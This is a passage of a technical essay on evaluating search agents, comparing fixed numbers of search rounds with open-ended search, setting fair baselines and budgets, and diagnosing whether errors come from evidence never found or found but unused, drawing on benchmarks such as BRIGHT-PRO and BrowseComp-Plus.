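|---|---|
| One round and exactly three | The value of repeated searching and extra text together |
| One large round and exactly three | The value of reading results before writing the next query |
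| Exactly three and at most three | The effect of letting the agent stop early |
| At most three and open-ended | The effect of letting the agent go past three rounds |

Comparing open-ended search with exactly three rounds mixes the effects in the last two rows, which can cancel out. An agent that stops too early on some questions and searches usefully for longer on others could score the same as the three-round baseline.

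On the Larkfield Bridge question, one large round would return 15 passages about the closure. The current repair cost might be in the twelfth, in which case the agent would gain as much from the large round as from three small ones. The Crossings Fund's list of awards would probably still be missing, as after any single search. If three rounds find the list and the large round doesn't, the benefit came from using earlier results to choose later searches.

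Matching the amount of text is difficult because repeated searches often return the same pages. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei et al., 2026) describes a run in which twelve rounds of five passages returned only 28 different documents. A single round of 60 passages would have given that agent about twice as much distinct text. The evaluator should therefore match the number of distinct passages. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) does this by listing the distinct Wikipedia pages an agent found, in order, and cutting the list to the same lengths as the results of a rival method that plans one precise query in advance. The rival found more of the relevant pages at every length, but it also used a different retriever, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of repeated searching.

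Some systems merge the results of several search rounds and pass only the ten highest-ranked passages to the model. *DetouR* (2026) tested a common merging method that ranks a passage higher when several searches return it. In 18.6% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 13.9% of HotpotQA questions, this method dropped a needed passage that the agent had found and that picking from each list in turn would have kept. An evaluator who merged results this way might wrongly conclude that later rounds add nothing, because the merging can drop the useful passages they found.

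### More searching or more text

*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, a 2026 paper on agents that search old chat logs, compares a full agent with a control that ran only the agent's own first query and passed on every result. The full agent scored 93.2 on one set of questions and the control 84.7. On another set, which has only 15 questions, the scores were 89.3 and 68.9. The difference reflects everything that happens after the first search, including the full agent's ability to read more text, so the gain may not come entirely from better queries.

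Other experiments gave the single-round system at least as much useful text as the agent. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared single-round methods that pick up to 30 passages with an agent that fetches one passage at a time from the same collection. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the agent running on Qwen3-8B read 2.47 passages on average and reached an F1 of 49.93. The best single-round method reached 45.19, and taking the highest-ranked passages reached 40.09 at best. More text therefore can't explain the agent's lead. The agent's advantage varied between models and question sets, so this result is not a general rule.

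*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on chemistry questions that require up to four linked facts. In one condition, the model received all the paragraphs the question writer had used in a single round, about 750 tokens for a four-step question. In another, it had to search for the evidence step by step. Models scored up to 25.6 percentage points higher when they searched, and the gains were largest for models without special training in reasoning.

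That is surprising, since the searching models had to find evidence that the others were given. Part of the gain probably comes from extra thinking, because the searching model revises its hypothesis after each search, while the model given the perfect evidence answers at once. An evaluator could test this by providing the right paragraphs one at a time, with the same pauses for reasoning. If the gap disappears, the gain came from the extra reasoning rather than the searches.

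### What to hold equal

Every condition should use the same model, reasoning effort, retriever and retriever settings. The number of passages per round, their maximum length and the total token limit should also match. Only the sentence in the prompt that sets the number of rounds should differ.

Changing the number of passages per round also changes how the agent searches. In *R²-Searcher* (2026), cutting the passages from three to one per search made the agent search more often, while raising them to seven made its answers worse. Too many passages can also hurt the large-round control. If that control scores below the ordinary single round, the model handles long inputs badly, and the evaluator should try a few sizes before concluding that repeated searching is better.

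A weak baseline also makes an agent look more valuable than it is. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports results on BRIGHT, a set of questions that need reasoning to find the right documents. The agent's recall for the top-ranked document was 49.6%, against 8.41% for a single search, and it used 2.6 times as many tokens. But *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) found that a carefully tuned fixed pipeline with re-ranking could match or beat an agent that cost up to 3.6 times as much. The evaluator should put as much effort into tuning the baseline as the agent.

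#### Several queries in one round

Rounds can also differ in how many queries they contain. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, controlled this by telling GPT-5 before each round how many tool calls to make, where a call is either a search or a request to open a page. They forced the model to answer when it reached the round limit. The table shows its accuracy on the first 100 BrowseComp questions:

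| Calls per round | Limit of 10 rounds | 25 rounds | 50 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 55% | 60% | 66% |
| 3 | 48% | 68% | 66% | 68% |
| 8 | 56% | 67% | 65% | 63% |

A ten-round baseline could thus score 44% or 56%, depending on a detail that a paper might not mention. With 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but the 12-point gap probably isn't. When the limit was 100 rounds, GPT-5 needed about half as many rounds with three calls per round as with one, and the 100 questions cost $65.70 instead of $102.50.

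Evaluators should fix the number of queries per round or count search calls as well as rounds. Allowing several queries per round is more realistic because deployed agents use them, but the open-ended agent and the baseline must then have the same allowance. Adding a condition with a single round of four queries shows how much an agent can gain by splitting up the question without seeing any results.

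#### Whether the agent knows its budget

An agent that knows it has only three rounds can plan for them. An agent that expects to search for an hour may spend the first three on background reading. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro different caps on BrowseComp, with and without a running display of the searches and page visits it had left:

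| Cap on searches | Display of remaining budget | Searches used | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 searches hardly changed how many the agent ran, because it usually stopped on its own long before reaching the cap. Papers should therefore report the average number of searches used as well as the cap.

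The agent did as well with the display under a cap of 10 as it did without it under a cap of 100. At a cap of 100, the display raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Some of the improvement may come from the accompanying advice on how to use tools at different budget levels. These accuracies are very low by current standards, and stronger models may plan better without help.

When comparing search policies, it makes sense to tell each agent its rule. If the fixed-round agent doesn't know how many rounds it has, the test would measure how well it handles being interrupted, which matters only if the product will interrupt it.

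#### Runs that end by force

An open-ended run can end because the agent chooses to stop or because it hits a limit, and the evaluator should count the two separately. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports how often an agent hit its limit while answering questions from a database of linked facts. The agent was told its limit and received a warning when it had used about 80% of its tool calls. With a limit of 10 calls, it ran out on 62 of 148 questions in one set and 118 of 258 in a larger one. With 30 calls, it ran out on only 3 and 11, and accuracy levelled off. When the limit has this little effect on the results, the evaluator can fairly call the search open-ended. Pilot runs at two limits, one double the other, are enough to check this on a new set of questions.

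#### Cutting a recorded run or starting again

Recording one long run per question and cutting it at several points gives fixed-round results with the least computation. *PrimeSeeker* (2026) scored recorded runs this way and found that most score curves flattened at around 60 to 80 tool calls. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) compared a system's first round with all four of its rounds on 2,509 facts that the system had to match to entries in a classification scheme. The later rounds replaced 13.8% of the candidates but didn't improve recall, which went from 0.550 to 0.544, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.016 to 0.002. Both scores came from the same run, so chance differences in the first search couldn't favour either one.

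However, a run cut off after three rounds is a poor substitute for a product that always searches three times, because the agent didn't know it would stop there and may have still been following a lead. Cutting recorded runs is a good way to choose promising numbers of rounds, but the evaluator should then run the chosen baseline from the start, with an agent that knows how many rounds it has.

### BRIGHT-PRO

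Zhao and colleagues released BRIGHT-PRO in May 2026 to compare retrievers, but it is also one of the few benchmarks that report results on the same questions both for a fixed number of search rounds and for agents that decide when to stop. Its 739 questions come from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, in fields such as biology, economics and robotics. One is whether Neanderthals needed vitamin C in their diet. Experts split each question into about four "reasoning aspects" that a good answer needs, weighted each aspect, and collected passages that support it.

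To limit the cost, the agents answer a sample of 175 questions, 25 from each of seven fields, using a fixed collection of documents. In the fixed protocol, the agent searches three times. Each round has one query and returns five passages, and after each round the model writes an answer from everything retrieved so far. In the adaptive protocol, the agent decides when to stop, with a limit of 100 rounds. GPT-5 grades the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer.

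These are the average quality scores for GPT-5-mini with three of the ten retrievers:

| Retriever | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Free stopping | Rounds used with free stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 3.95 | 4.26 | 4.31 | 4.43 | 5.10 |
| GTE-7B | 3.84 | 4.13 | 4.23 | 4.51 | 6.67 |
| BM25 | 3.67 | 4.05 | 4.12 | 4.42 | 5.73 |

The second round of search helped most. With the best retriever, BGE-Reasoner-8B, it added 0.31 points, and the third round added 0.05. Letting the agent decide when to stop added another 0.12 over about two more rounds. Weaker retrievers gained more from this. BM25, which only matches keywords, trailed BGE-Reasoner-8B by 0.19 points after three rounds, but by only 0.01 when the agent could keep searching and make up for the weaker retriever with extra queries.

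The comparison between three rounds and free stopping has some flaws as a test of search policy. The prompt told the agent to search over many turns, so it wasn't planning for three rounds. The answers were also written differently. For the fixed rounds, a separate prompt asked the model to write an answer from a list of documents. Under free stopping, the agent wrote its answer at the end of its own conversation, with its earlier reasoning available. Part of the 0.12-point gap could come from that difference. Giving the separate prompt all the documents from the free-stopping run would show whether it does, and would require one more answer per question.

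BRIGHT-PRO's fixed protocol also ends at three rounds, while the agent used at least five on average when it could choose how many to run. The results therefore show that five or more rounds are somewhat better than three, but not whether letting the agent decide when to stop is better than always searching five times.

### The price of a round

To combine quality and effort, Zhao and colleagues use an efficiency score:

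Efficiency = quality × e^(−0.05(R − 1))

*R* is the number of rounds. Since e^(−0.05) is about 0.951, each round after the first takes away about 5% of the score. Zhao and colleagues report this score only for free stopping, but it can also be worked out for the fixed rounds from their published averages. For BGE-Reasoner-8B:

- One round: 3.95 × 1 = 3.95
- Two rounds: 4.26 × 0.951 = 4.05
- Three rounds: 4.31 × 0.905 = 3.90
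- Free stopping: reported as 3.65

By the benchmark's formula, stopping after two rounds scores better than letting the agent decide when to stop, and this holds for all ten retrievers. Putting the average of 5.10 rounds into the formula gives 3.61 for letting the agent decide, instead of the researchers' 3.65, presumably because they scored each question first and then averaged.

The verdict depends on the 0.05, however, and a different penalty changes it. The next table repeats the calculation for BGE-Reasoner-8B with other penalties, using the average number of rounds for free stopping:

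| Penalty per round | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Free stopping | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.95 | 4.26 | 4.31 | 4.43 | Free stopping |
| 0.01 | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.22 | 4.25 | Free stopping |
| 0.02 | 3.95 | 4.18 | 4.14 | 4.08 | Two rounds |
| 0.05 | 3.95 | 4.05 | 3.90 | 3.61 | Two rounds |
| 0.10 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.53 | 2.94 | One round |

Free stopping and two rounds score the same when 4.43 × e^(−4.10γ) = 4.26 × e^(−γ), where γ is the penalty per round. This gives γ = ln(4.43 / 4.26) / 3.10 ≈ 0.013, so free stopping scores higher only if the penalty is below about 1.3% per round, roughly a quarter of the benchmark's penalty. With BM25, where extra rounds help more, the break-even penalty is about 2.3% per round.

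The penalty also affects how retrievers rank. When the agent could decide when to stop, GTE-7B led to better answers than BGE-Reasoner-8B (4.51 against 4.43) but needed 1.57 more rounds. GTE-7B therefore ranks higher only if the penalty is below about 0.011.

A 5% penalty may suit a chat product whose users are waiting for a reply, but for a lawyer who will act on a report, 0.17 points of quality could easily be worth three more rounds that cost a few cents. The evaluator should publish quality and cost separately, along with the break-even price, so that readers can compare that price with what they would pay.

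It is also better to measure cost in money than in rounds. Liu and colleagues add the price of a run's tokens to the price of its searches and page visits. Unlike a count of rounds, this total includes the cost of the extra tokens that later rounds use because the model rereads its earlier results each time. Providers charge less for text the model has already processed, which reduces this extra cost. The evaluator can record the waiting time in the same runs.

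### BCAS

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, tested search caps in March with a program called Budget-Constrained Agentic Search (BCAS). BCAS shows a model how many searches and tokens it has left, and removes the search tool once the model reaches the cap. They compared caps of one, two and three searches with unlimited search, using five passages per search, and tested six models on about 500 questions from each of three question sets.

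GPT-4o-mini marked the answers right or wrong. The researchers checked 600 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with five. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | At most 1 search | At most 2 | At most 3 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.2% | 86.1% | 86.7% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.4% | 74.3% | 78.2% | 80.5% |
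| DeepSeek V3 | 61.0% | 72.0% | 80.5% | 77.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.4% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 48.2% | 68.3% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 65.3% |

Every model gained a lot from the second search. With more than three searches, o4-mini gained another 6 points, while DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 lost between 2.5 and 5. If the grade differs between two conditions on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 2 points, so the smallest of these drops could be chance, but Qwen 3's probably isn't.

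The "unlimited" runs still had a limit of 16,000 tokens, which may explain some of the losses. When McCleary and Ghawaly allowed only 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3 scored 54.7% on HotpotQA with unlimited searches, 23 points lower than with 16,000. The 16,000-token limit may still have ended some runs early, and a model that uses more tokens on searches has fewer left for working out the answer. Alternatively, the extra passages may have distracted the weaker models. Running the same test with a far higher token limit would show which explanation is right.

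The losses also disappeared when the models wrote a plan first. With planning and unlimited searches, DeepSeek V3 scored 83.7%, Gemma 3 76.7% and Qwen 3 75.3%, all higher than with three searches and no plan. McCleary and Ghawaly didn't test planning with the three-search cap, so we can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the extra searches.

The useful number of searches depends on the model and the questions. McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy rises up to about three searches and then levels off, which fits most of the models on HotpotQA but not some other results. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the hardest of the three question sets, GPT-4.1-mini went from 42.0% with three searches to 54.4% with unlimited searches. DeepSeek V3 rose from 71.1% to 86.0% on TriviaQA. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at around 85% on TriviaQA whatever the cap, perhaps because it already knew many of the answers.

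BCAS also leaves out two conditions an evaluator would want. It doesn't test a fixed schedule, because its caps are maximums and a model could stop sooner. McCleary and Ghawaly acknowledge that they also included no plain single-round baseline, in which the program searches with the user's question and the model only reads the results.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the questions are much easier than today's research tasks. The answer to a HotpotQA question is typically a name or date found by combining two articles. BCAS is more useful as an example of how to test search caps than as a guide to how many searches a current agent needs for a report.

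### Whether the agent stops in the right place

A fixed number of search rounds is too many for easy questions and too few for hard ones. An agent that judges well when to stop would use the same total number of rounds more effectively. To test this, the evaluator has to compare the agent with a fixed schedule whose number of rounds is about the same as the agent's average.

Park, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Stop-RAG*, tested three stopping rules for the same search system, which ran on Llama 3.1 8B and kept one document per round. The first rule always ran ten rounds. The second asked the model after each round whether it had enough. The third used a small separate model, which the researchers had trained to predict whether further searching would improve the answer. Each set had 1,000 test questions:

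| Stopping rule | MuSiQue F1 | Average rounds | 2WikiMultihopQA F1 | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten rounds | 44.8 | 10.0 | 73.1 | 10.0 |
| The model decides | 44.6 | 7.6 | 73.3 | 5.0 |
| Trained controller | 47.0 | 8.6 | 75.7 | 5.1 |

Letting the model decide when to stop searching halved the number of rounds on 2WikiMultihopQA without changing the score. The trained controller averaged almost the same number of rounds as the model did but scored 2.4 points higher, so it must have stopped at better moments. The comparison did not include always searching five times, which might have scored as well as letting the model decide.

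*TRIO* (2026) tests more fixed schedules, comparing a flexible system that can stop after one, two or three rounds with versions that always search one to five times. The flexible system did best on both sets of questions. On one of them, MuSiQue, the fixed versions improved slightly at first and then got worse as the rounds increased. Since the fixed schedules include every length the flexible system could choose, this is better evidence that choosing when to stop helps. The evidence would be weaker if the researchers had trained the system with flexible stopping, because the fixed versions would then have been running in a way they weren't trained for.

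Pu (2026), in *BELIEFRAG*, compared one round, a fixed multi-round schedule and an adaptive controller under the same conditions. All used the gpt-oss-120b model, five passages per search, at most three searches and a limit of 12,000 tokens. The figures are averages over six question sets with 100 questions each:

| Method | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.407 | 100 |
| One round | 0.514 | 2,820 |
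| Fixed multi-round schedule | 0.555 | 6,350 |
| Adaptive controller (BeliefRAG) | 0.572 | 3,890 |

The adaptive controller scored slightly higher than the fixed schedule with 39% fewer tokens. Besides deciding when to stop, it removes unreliable passages and rewrites the query to replace them. When Pu switched off that correction, accuracy on the questions that need several facts fell from 0.680 to 0.630, so a developer who copied only the stopping rule would probably get less than the full gain.

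Pu also ran a control for the stopping rule. The controller stops searching when a score for whether the question is answerable crosses a threshold. Pu swapped the scores between comparable points in different runs, so that the controller received plausible scores unrelated to the question. Accuracy fell from 0.685 to 0.650, and the average number of searches rose from 1.48 to 1.81. An evaluator can apply the same idea to any agent by shuffling its round counts among the questions, which keeps the total amount of searching the same but removes the match between rounds and questions.

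### How many rounds the baseline should have

Three rounds make a very weak baseline on hard questions. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5 a limit of 100 rounds, with one call per round, it used about 46 on average. It did much worse when they stopped it at 10. Open-ended search would beat a three-round baseline on BrowseComp by a huge margin, but that would show only that three rounds aren't enough.

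The evaluator can find a fairer number with a pilot, running the open-ended agent on perhaps 50 questions that won't be in the final test and noting the average number of rounds. One baseline should use that average, so that it costs about the same as open-ended search. A second, with a third or a quarter as many rounds, shows how much quality a cheaper product would lose. For BRIGHT-PRO with its best retriever, the first baseline would have had five rounds and the second would have had one or two.

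With these baselines, the large-round control and open-ended search, the evaluator has to run at least four conditions on every question. If the budget is too small to do that on enough questions to detect a difference of a few points, the short baseline is the easiest to drop, because truncating the recorded open-ended runs gives a rough estimate of its score. The baseline that matches the open-ended agent's average number of rounds should stay, because without it a higher score for open-ended search may reflect only the larger number of rounds.

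## Finding out why extra search helps or fails

Comparing open-ended search with a fixed number of rounds can show whether extra searching helped, but not why. An agent that gains nothing from its last ten searches may already have had the answer, may have been looking in the wrong place, or may have found the right page and ignored it. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by reading the trajectories alongside the human relevance judgments.

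### One run, search by search

Suppose the question is how much the Larkfield Bridge received from the fund that is paying for its repair. The correct answer is £31 million. Annotators have labelled four documents as evidence. A newspaper article and the inspection report supply clues, while the fund's award list and its press release both give the amount, which makes them the gold documents. The agent searches six times:

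| Search | Query | Labelled documents in the results | Evidence found so far | Gold found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larkfield Bridge repair funding | Newspaper article | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 2 | Larkfield Bridge closure cause | Inspection report | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | Larkfield Bridge repair grant | Newspaper article again | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 4 | Crossings Fund awards | Award list | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
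| 5 | Crossings Fund Larkfield Bridge | Award list and inspection report again | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 6 | Larkfield Bridge grant amount | None | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

The agent answers "£20 million" without ever opening the award list. It read in the list's snippet that the fund pays half, so it halved the newspaper's outdated figure of £40 million.

Cumulative recall is the share of the labelled documents that have appeared in the results so far. Here it is 25%, 50%, 50%, 75%, 75% and 75% after searches 1 to 6. The first gold document appears at search 4, and the last two searches find no new labelled documents. Because a gold document appeared and the answer was still wrong, this error counts as evidence found but not used. If neither the award list nor the press release had appeared in the results, it would count as evidence never found.

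These measures need some care because more than one document can contain the same answer. The agent missed the press release, but this did no harm, since the award list gives the same amount. BrowseComp-Plus, the collection that most of these studies use, also repeats answers. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) counts a median of two copies of the answer per question and gives full credit for finding any one.

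The inspection report doesn't contain the answer, but it led the agent to the Crossings Fund. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) calls such documents "bridge evidence" and points out that the usual relevance measures score them too low. If annotators hadn't labelled the report, search 2 would look wasted.

A correct answer can also come from the model's memory. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) checks for this by recording whether the agent names the answer before it appears in any search result.

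### Six agents on the same questions

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) applied these measures in August to six agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Every agent had the same retriever, which returned five snippets per search, and a tool for opening a full document. A run could last up to 128 turns or 150 minutes.

| Agent | Accuracy | Average share of gold documents found | Median searches | Median tokens of text | Runs with no answer |
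|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 52,000 | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 68,000 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 72,000 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 66,000 | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 84,000 | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 86,000 | 12.8% |

The most accurate of the six agents searched least, and the least accurate searched most. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of evidence found in the first 25 searches, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line, but only 0.16 with the average amount of text in the agent's context.

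Six agents are very few for a correlation, and a stronger model might be better at both finding evidence and using it. Liu and Zhu therefore also compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. This is much better evidence that finding the right page matters, because question difficulty is the same for both groups. It also shows that these agents could hardly ever answer from memory.

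The number of searches also hides differences in how agents search. GLM 5.1 sent nearly two queries at a time, so it needed about 11 search rounds per question, compared with 32 for gpt-oss-120b. On average, gpt-oss-120b used about three times as many rounds but only 1.6 times as many search calls.

Liu and Zhu repeated the test with four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions, using the live web. The live web has no relevance labels, so a language model judged whether each run had gathered enough facts to answer the question. Accuracy again correlated strongly with the evidence gathered (0.99) and only weakly with the number of calls (0.12). An evaluator without labels can use the same method, but should check a sample of the model's judgments by hand.

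### Evidence never found and evidence not used

In five of the six agents, between 51.6% and 64.1% of wrong or missing answers came from runs in which no gold document ever appeared. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, made 52.0% of its errors after it had found one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within a point of Kimi on accuracy, but more of its errors came from runs in which no gold document appeared, so the two agents need different improvements.

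Runs that end without an answer can distort this split. Without them, the share of Kimi's errors in which it never found the evidence falls from 48.0% to 24.4%, so when Kimi did give a wrong answer, it had usually seen a gold document. Evaluators should report unfinished runs separately. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) also separates wrong answers from runs in which the agent admits that it doesn't know.

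Of the runs that never found a gold document, 55% to 67% found no labelled document of any kind, so the agent was searching in the wrong area. In the rest, it found some of the clues but missed the last step.

"Found but not used" covers several failures, because a document counts as found once it appears in a list of results. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces five wrong runs by hand. In three, no gold page appeared in the results. In the fourth, the results included three of the four gold pages, but the agent opened a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque" instead of Taj-ul-Masajid. In the fifth, the only one that better reading of opened pages would fix, the agent had the right evidence but answered "white" instead of "red".

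Agents can often fail to open the gold page even when it appears in their search results. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave agents a wrong hint about the answer. A Qwen3.5 agent adopted the hint in ten runs. The gold page was in its results in eight of these runs, but it opened the page in only three.

The agent may also lack the rest of the evidence. Liu and Zhu count an error as found but not used once a single gold document has appeared, but a page that contains the answer doesn't always show that it is the answer. If the award list gives grants for 40 bridges, an agent that doesn't yet know which bridge the question describes still has to search. In 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's found-but-not-used errors, the agent had found only some of the gold documents.

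The evaluator can test reading on its own by giving the agent's model the labelled documents and no search tool. Liu and Zhu did this with GPT-4o, which answered 87.5% of the questions. The other 12.5% aren't necessarily impossible, since GPT-4.1 reached 93.49% in the original check of the collection. Using the agent's own model is better because the result then shows how many errors that model would make with perfect searching.

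Some answers marked wrong may only be badly formatted. Liu and Zhu compared the text of each wrong answer with the correct one and found close matches in 17.7% to 19.9% of the errors of three agents. They suggest that fixing the format would correct roughly that share of errors. This is probably too optimistic, because "£37 million" and "£31 million" also match closely, and GPT-4o had already judged these answers wrong. Someone should read the close matches before counting them as correct.

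### What a cap of 20 searches would cost

Liu and Zhu estimate that a cap of 20 searches would keep between 86.3% and 92.4% of each agent's accuracy, and a cap of 40 between 97.0% and 99.8%. They didn't run the agents with a cap. They took the questions that each agent had answered correctly in its full run and counted a question as kept in two cases:

- a gold document had appeared by search 20
- no gold document had appeared at any point, so the cap couldn't have removed one

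The estimate assumes that a run cut off at search 20 would give the same answer as the full run. Suppose the award list appeared at search 12, but the agent opened it only at search 26, after ruling out two other bridges. The estimate counts this question as kept, although the agent would probably have got it wrong at search 20. The second case can also inflate the estimate, because the agent may have found its answer at search 35 on a page that nobody had labelled. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on how many of the recorded correct answers would still be correct under the cap.

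For an agent that scores 74%, even the upper bound means losing about 6 to 10 points, which is more than many of the differences between search policies that evaluators try to detect.

A real cap could also turn some failures into correct answers, which the estimate leaves out. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer in 38.0% of its runs, mostly because it had collected more text than it could read. Based on the published percentages, about 120 of these 315 unanswered runs had found a gold document. Forcing an answer at search 20 might have produced correct answers in some of them.

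Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption directly in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*. They paused seven agents at every step, asked a copy of each for its answer so far, and let the original run continue undisturbed. On BrowseComp-Plus, four agents were close to their final accuracy after several steps, and a fifth usually stopped soon after finding the answer. The other two, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch, kept improving gradually, so an early cap would reduce their accuracy more.

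Asking the agent for an answer at every step requires extra model calls but no extra searches. This is a better way to choose a cap than looking at when the agent retrieves the gold documents, though the agent still doesn't know in advance that it will have to stop.

### Why other studies point towards more searching

By contrast, Tang, Fang and colleagues found in *SciExplore* (July 2026) that systems scored higher when they searched more. Their benchmark has 103 expert-written science tasks, such as finding a paper from a vague description or building a comparison table from many papers. GPT-5.1 with a search tool made fewer than two searches per question and scored 21.61% overall, while OpenAI Deep Research, which searched heavily, scored 49.39%.

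Besides the number of searches, these systems differ in their models, prompts and tools, and some developers trained their models specifically for research. Google's deep research product is also an exception to the pattern. It scored 39.30%, below the 46.46% that Gemini 3 Pro reached with an ordinary search tool. SciExplore therefore can't show that GPT-5.1 would have scored higher if it had searched more.

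Whether extra search helps also depends on the task. An agent can stop searching once it finds the single answer to a BrowseComp question. A comparison table needs an entry for every relevant paper, and the best system found only about 30% of the entries, so more searching plausibly helps on that kind of task.

On the 300 hand-written questions about Korea in *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), nine of the ten models with complete results used more searches when they were wrong than when they were right. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.21 searches in wrong runs and 7.09 in correct ones, out of a maximum of 10.

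Harder questions lead to both more searches and more wrong answers, so a link between the two doesn't show that searching causes errors. Suppose an agent gets 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It runs 5 searches on each easy question and gets 90 right. On the hard ones, it would get 10 right if it stopped after 5 searches, but it continues to 30 searches and gets 30 right. Its correct runs average about 11 searches and its wrong runs about 27, even though the extra searching added 20 correct answers.

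Lee and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a controlled test on 100 questions. They doubled the budget from 10 searches to 20 and kept everything else the same:

| Model | Budget of 10 | Budget of 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 29% | 28% | −1 point |
| K-EXAONE | 12% | 16% | +4 points |

This is the right kind of comparison because the same model answers the same questions, but it is too small to settle much. In the earlier worked example, 100 questions gave a standard error of 4 points, so chance could easily produce either change. Both models are fairly weak on this benchmark, and Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the test with GPT-5.5, whose wrong runs came close to the limit.

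### Forcing the number of searches

An evaluator can remove the effect of question difficulty by making one model search a set number of times on every question, as Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) did with Qwen2.5-14B in *AutoSearch*. Unlike the caps that McCleary and Ghawaly tested, this method doesn't let the model stop early.

On Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough, a single search gave nearly the best accuracy. On Bamboogle, whose questions combine several facts, accuracy rose until the third search and then fell. Of the smaller models tested on Bamboogle, a 7B version peaked at two searches, while a 3B version kept improving up to the largest number tested. The best number of searches didn't consistently rise or fall with model size.

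Sun and colleagues also measured an over-searching ratio, the share of questions that the model could have answered correctly before its last search. The evaluator calculates it by asking the model for an answer after every search. If a model makes three searches on each of 100 questions and has the right answer to 40 of them after the first or second search, the ratio is 40%.

The ratio rose with the number of forced searches on both question sets. Part of that rise is automatic, because each extra search creates another point at which an earlier answer could have been right. The evaluator should therefore also check accuracy. If the ratio rises while accuracy stays level, the extra searches use resources without helping, and if accuracy falls, they are doing harm.

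A high ratio also doesn't prove that the agent should have stopped. Unlike the evaluator, the agent doesn't know the right answer, and its early answer may have been a guess that a later search confirmed. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treats the first correct answer as the ideal stopping point and calculates that models searched 70.5% more than they needed to. Partly because single runs are noisy, the paper's main measure is instead the number of tokens used per correct answer, which an evaluator can calculate without deciding when each run should have stopped.

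### Evidence that the model has and doesn't use

More searching can't help a model that doesn't use the results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied this in October with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna had to say whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched once, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss five months earlier.

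Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases when using its normal web search. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same saved search results, which always included a page with the current fact. Of the answers based only on snippets, 6.4% were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

That difference doesn't prove that opening the page helped, since models may skip pages more often on certain kinds of question. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers took about 50 false claims about which club a player belonged to. They compared how the model did when it had to find the player's page in the search results and when they put the page directly into the prompt.

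| Model | Accepted the false claim when searching | Accepted it with the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma hadn't opened a page in any of its 14 failures, so the problem was its decision not to open one. Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 false claims when the page was in its context. The researchers examined how its predictions formed inside the network and found that in many of the failures the new club led at first, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. Qwen3-8B needs help using evidence as well as finding it.

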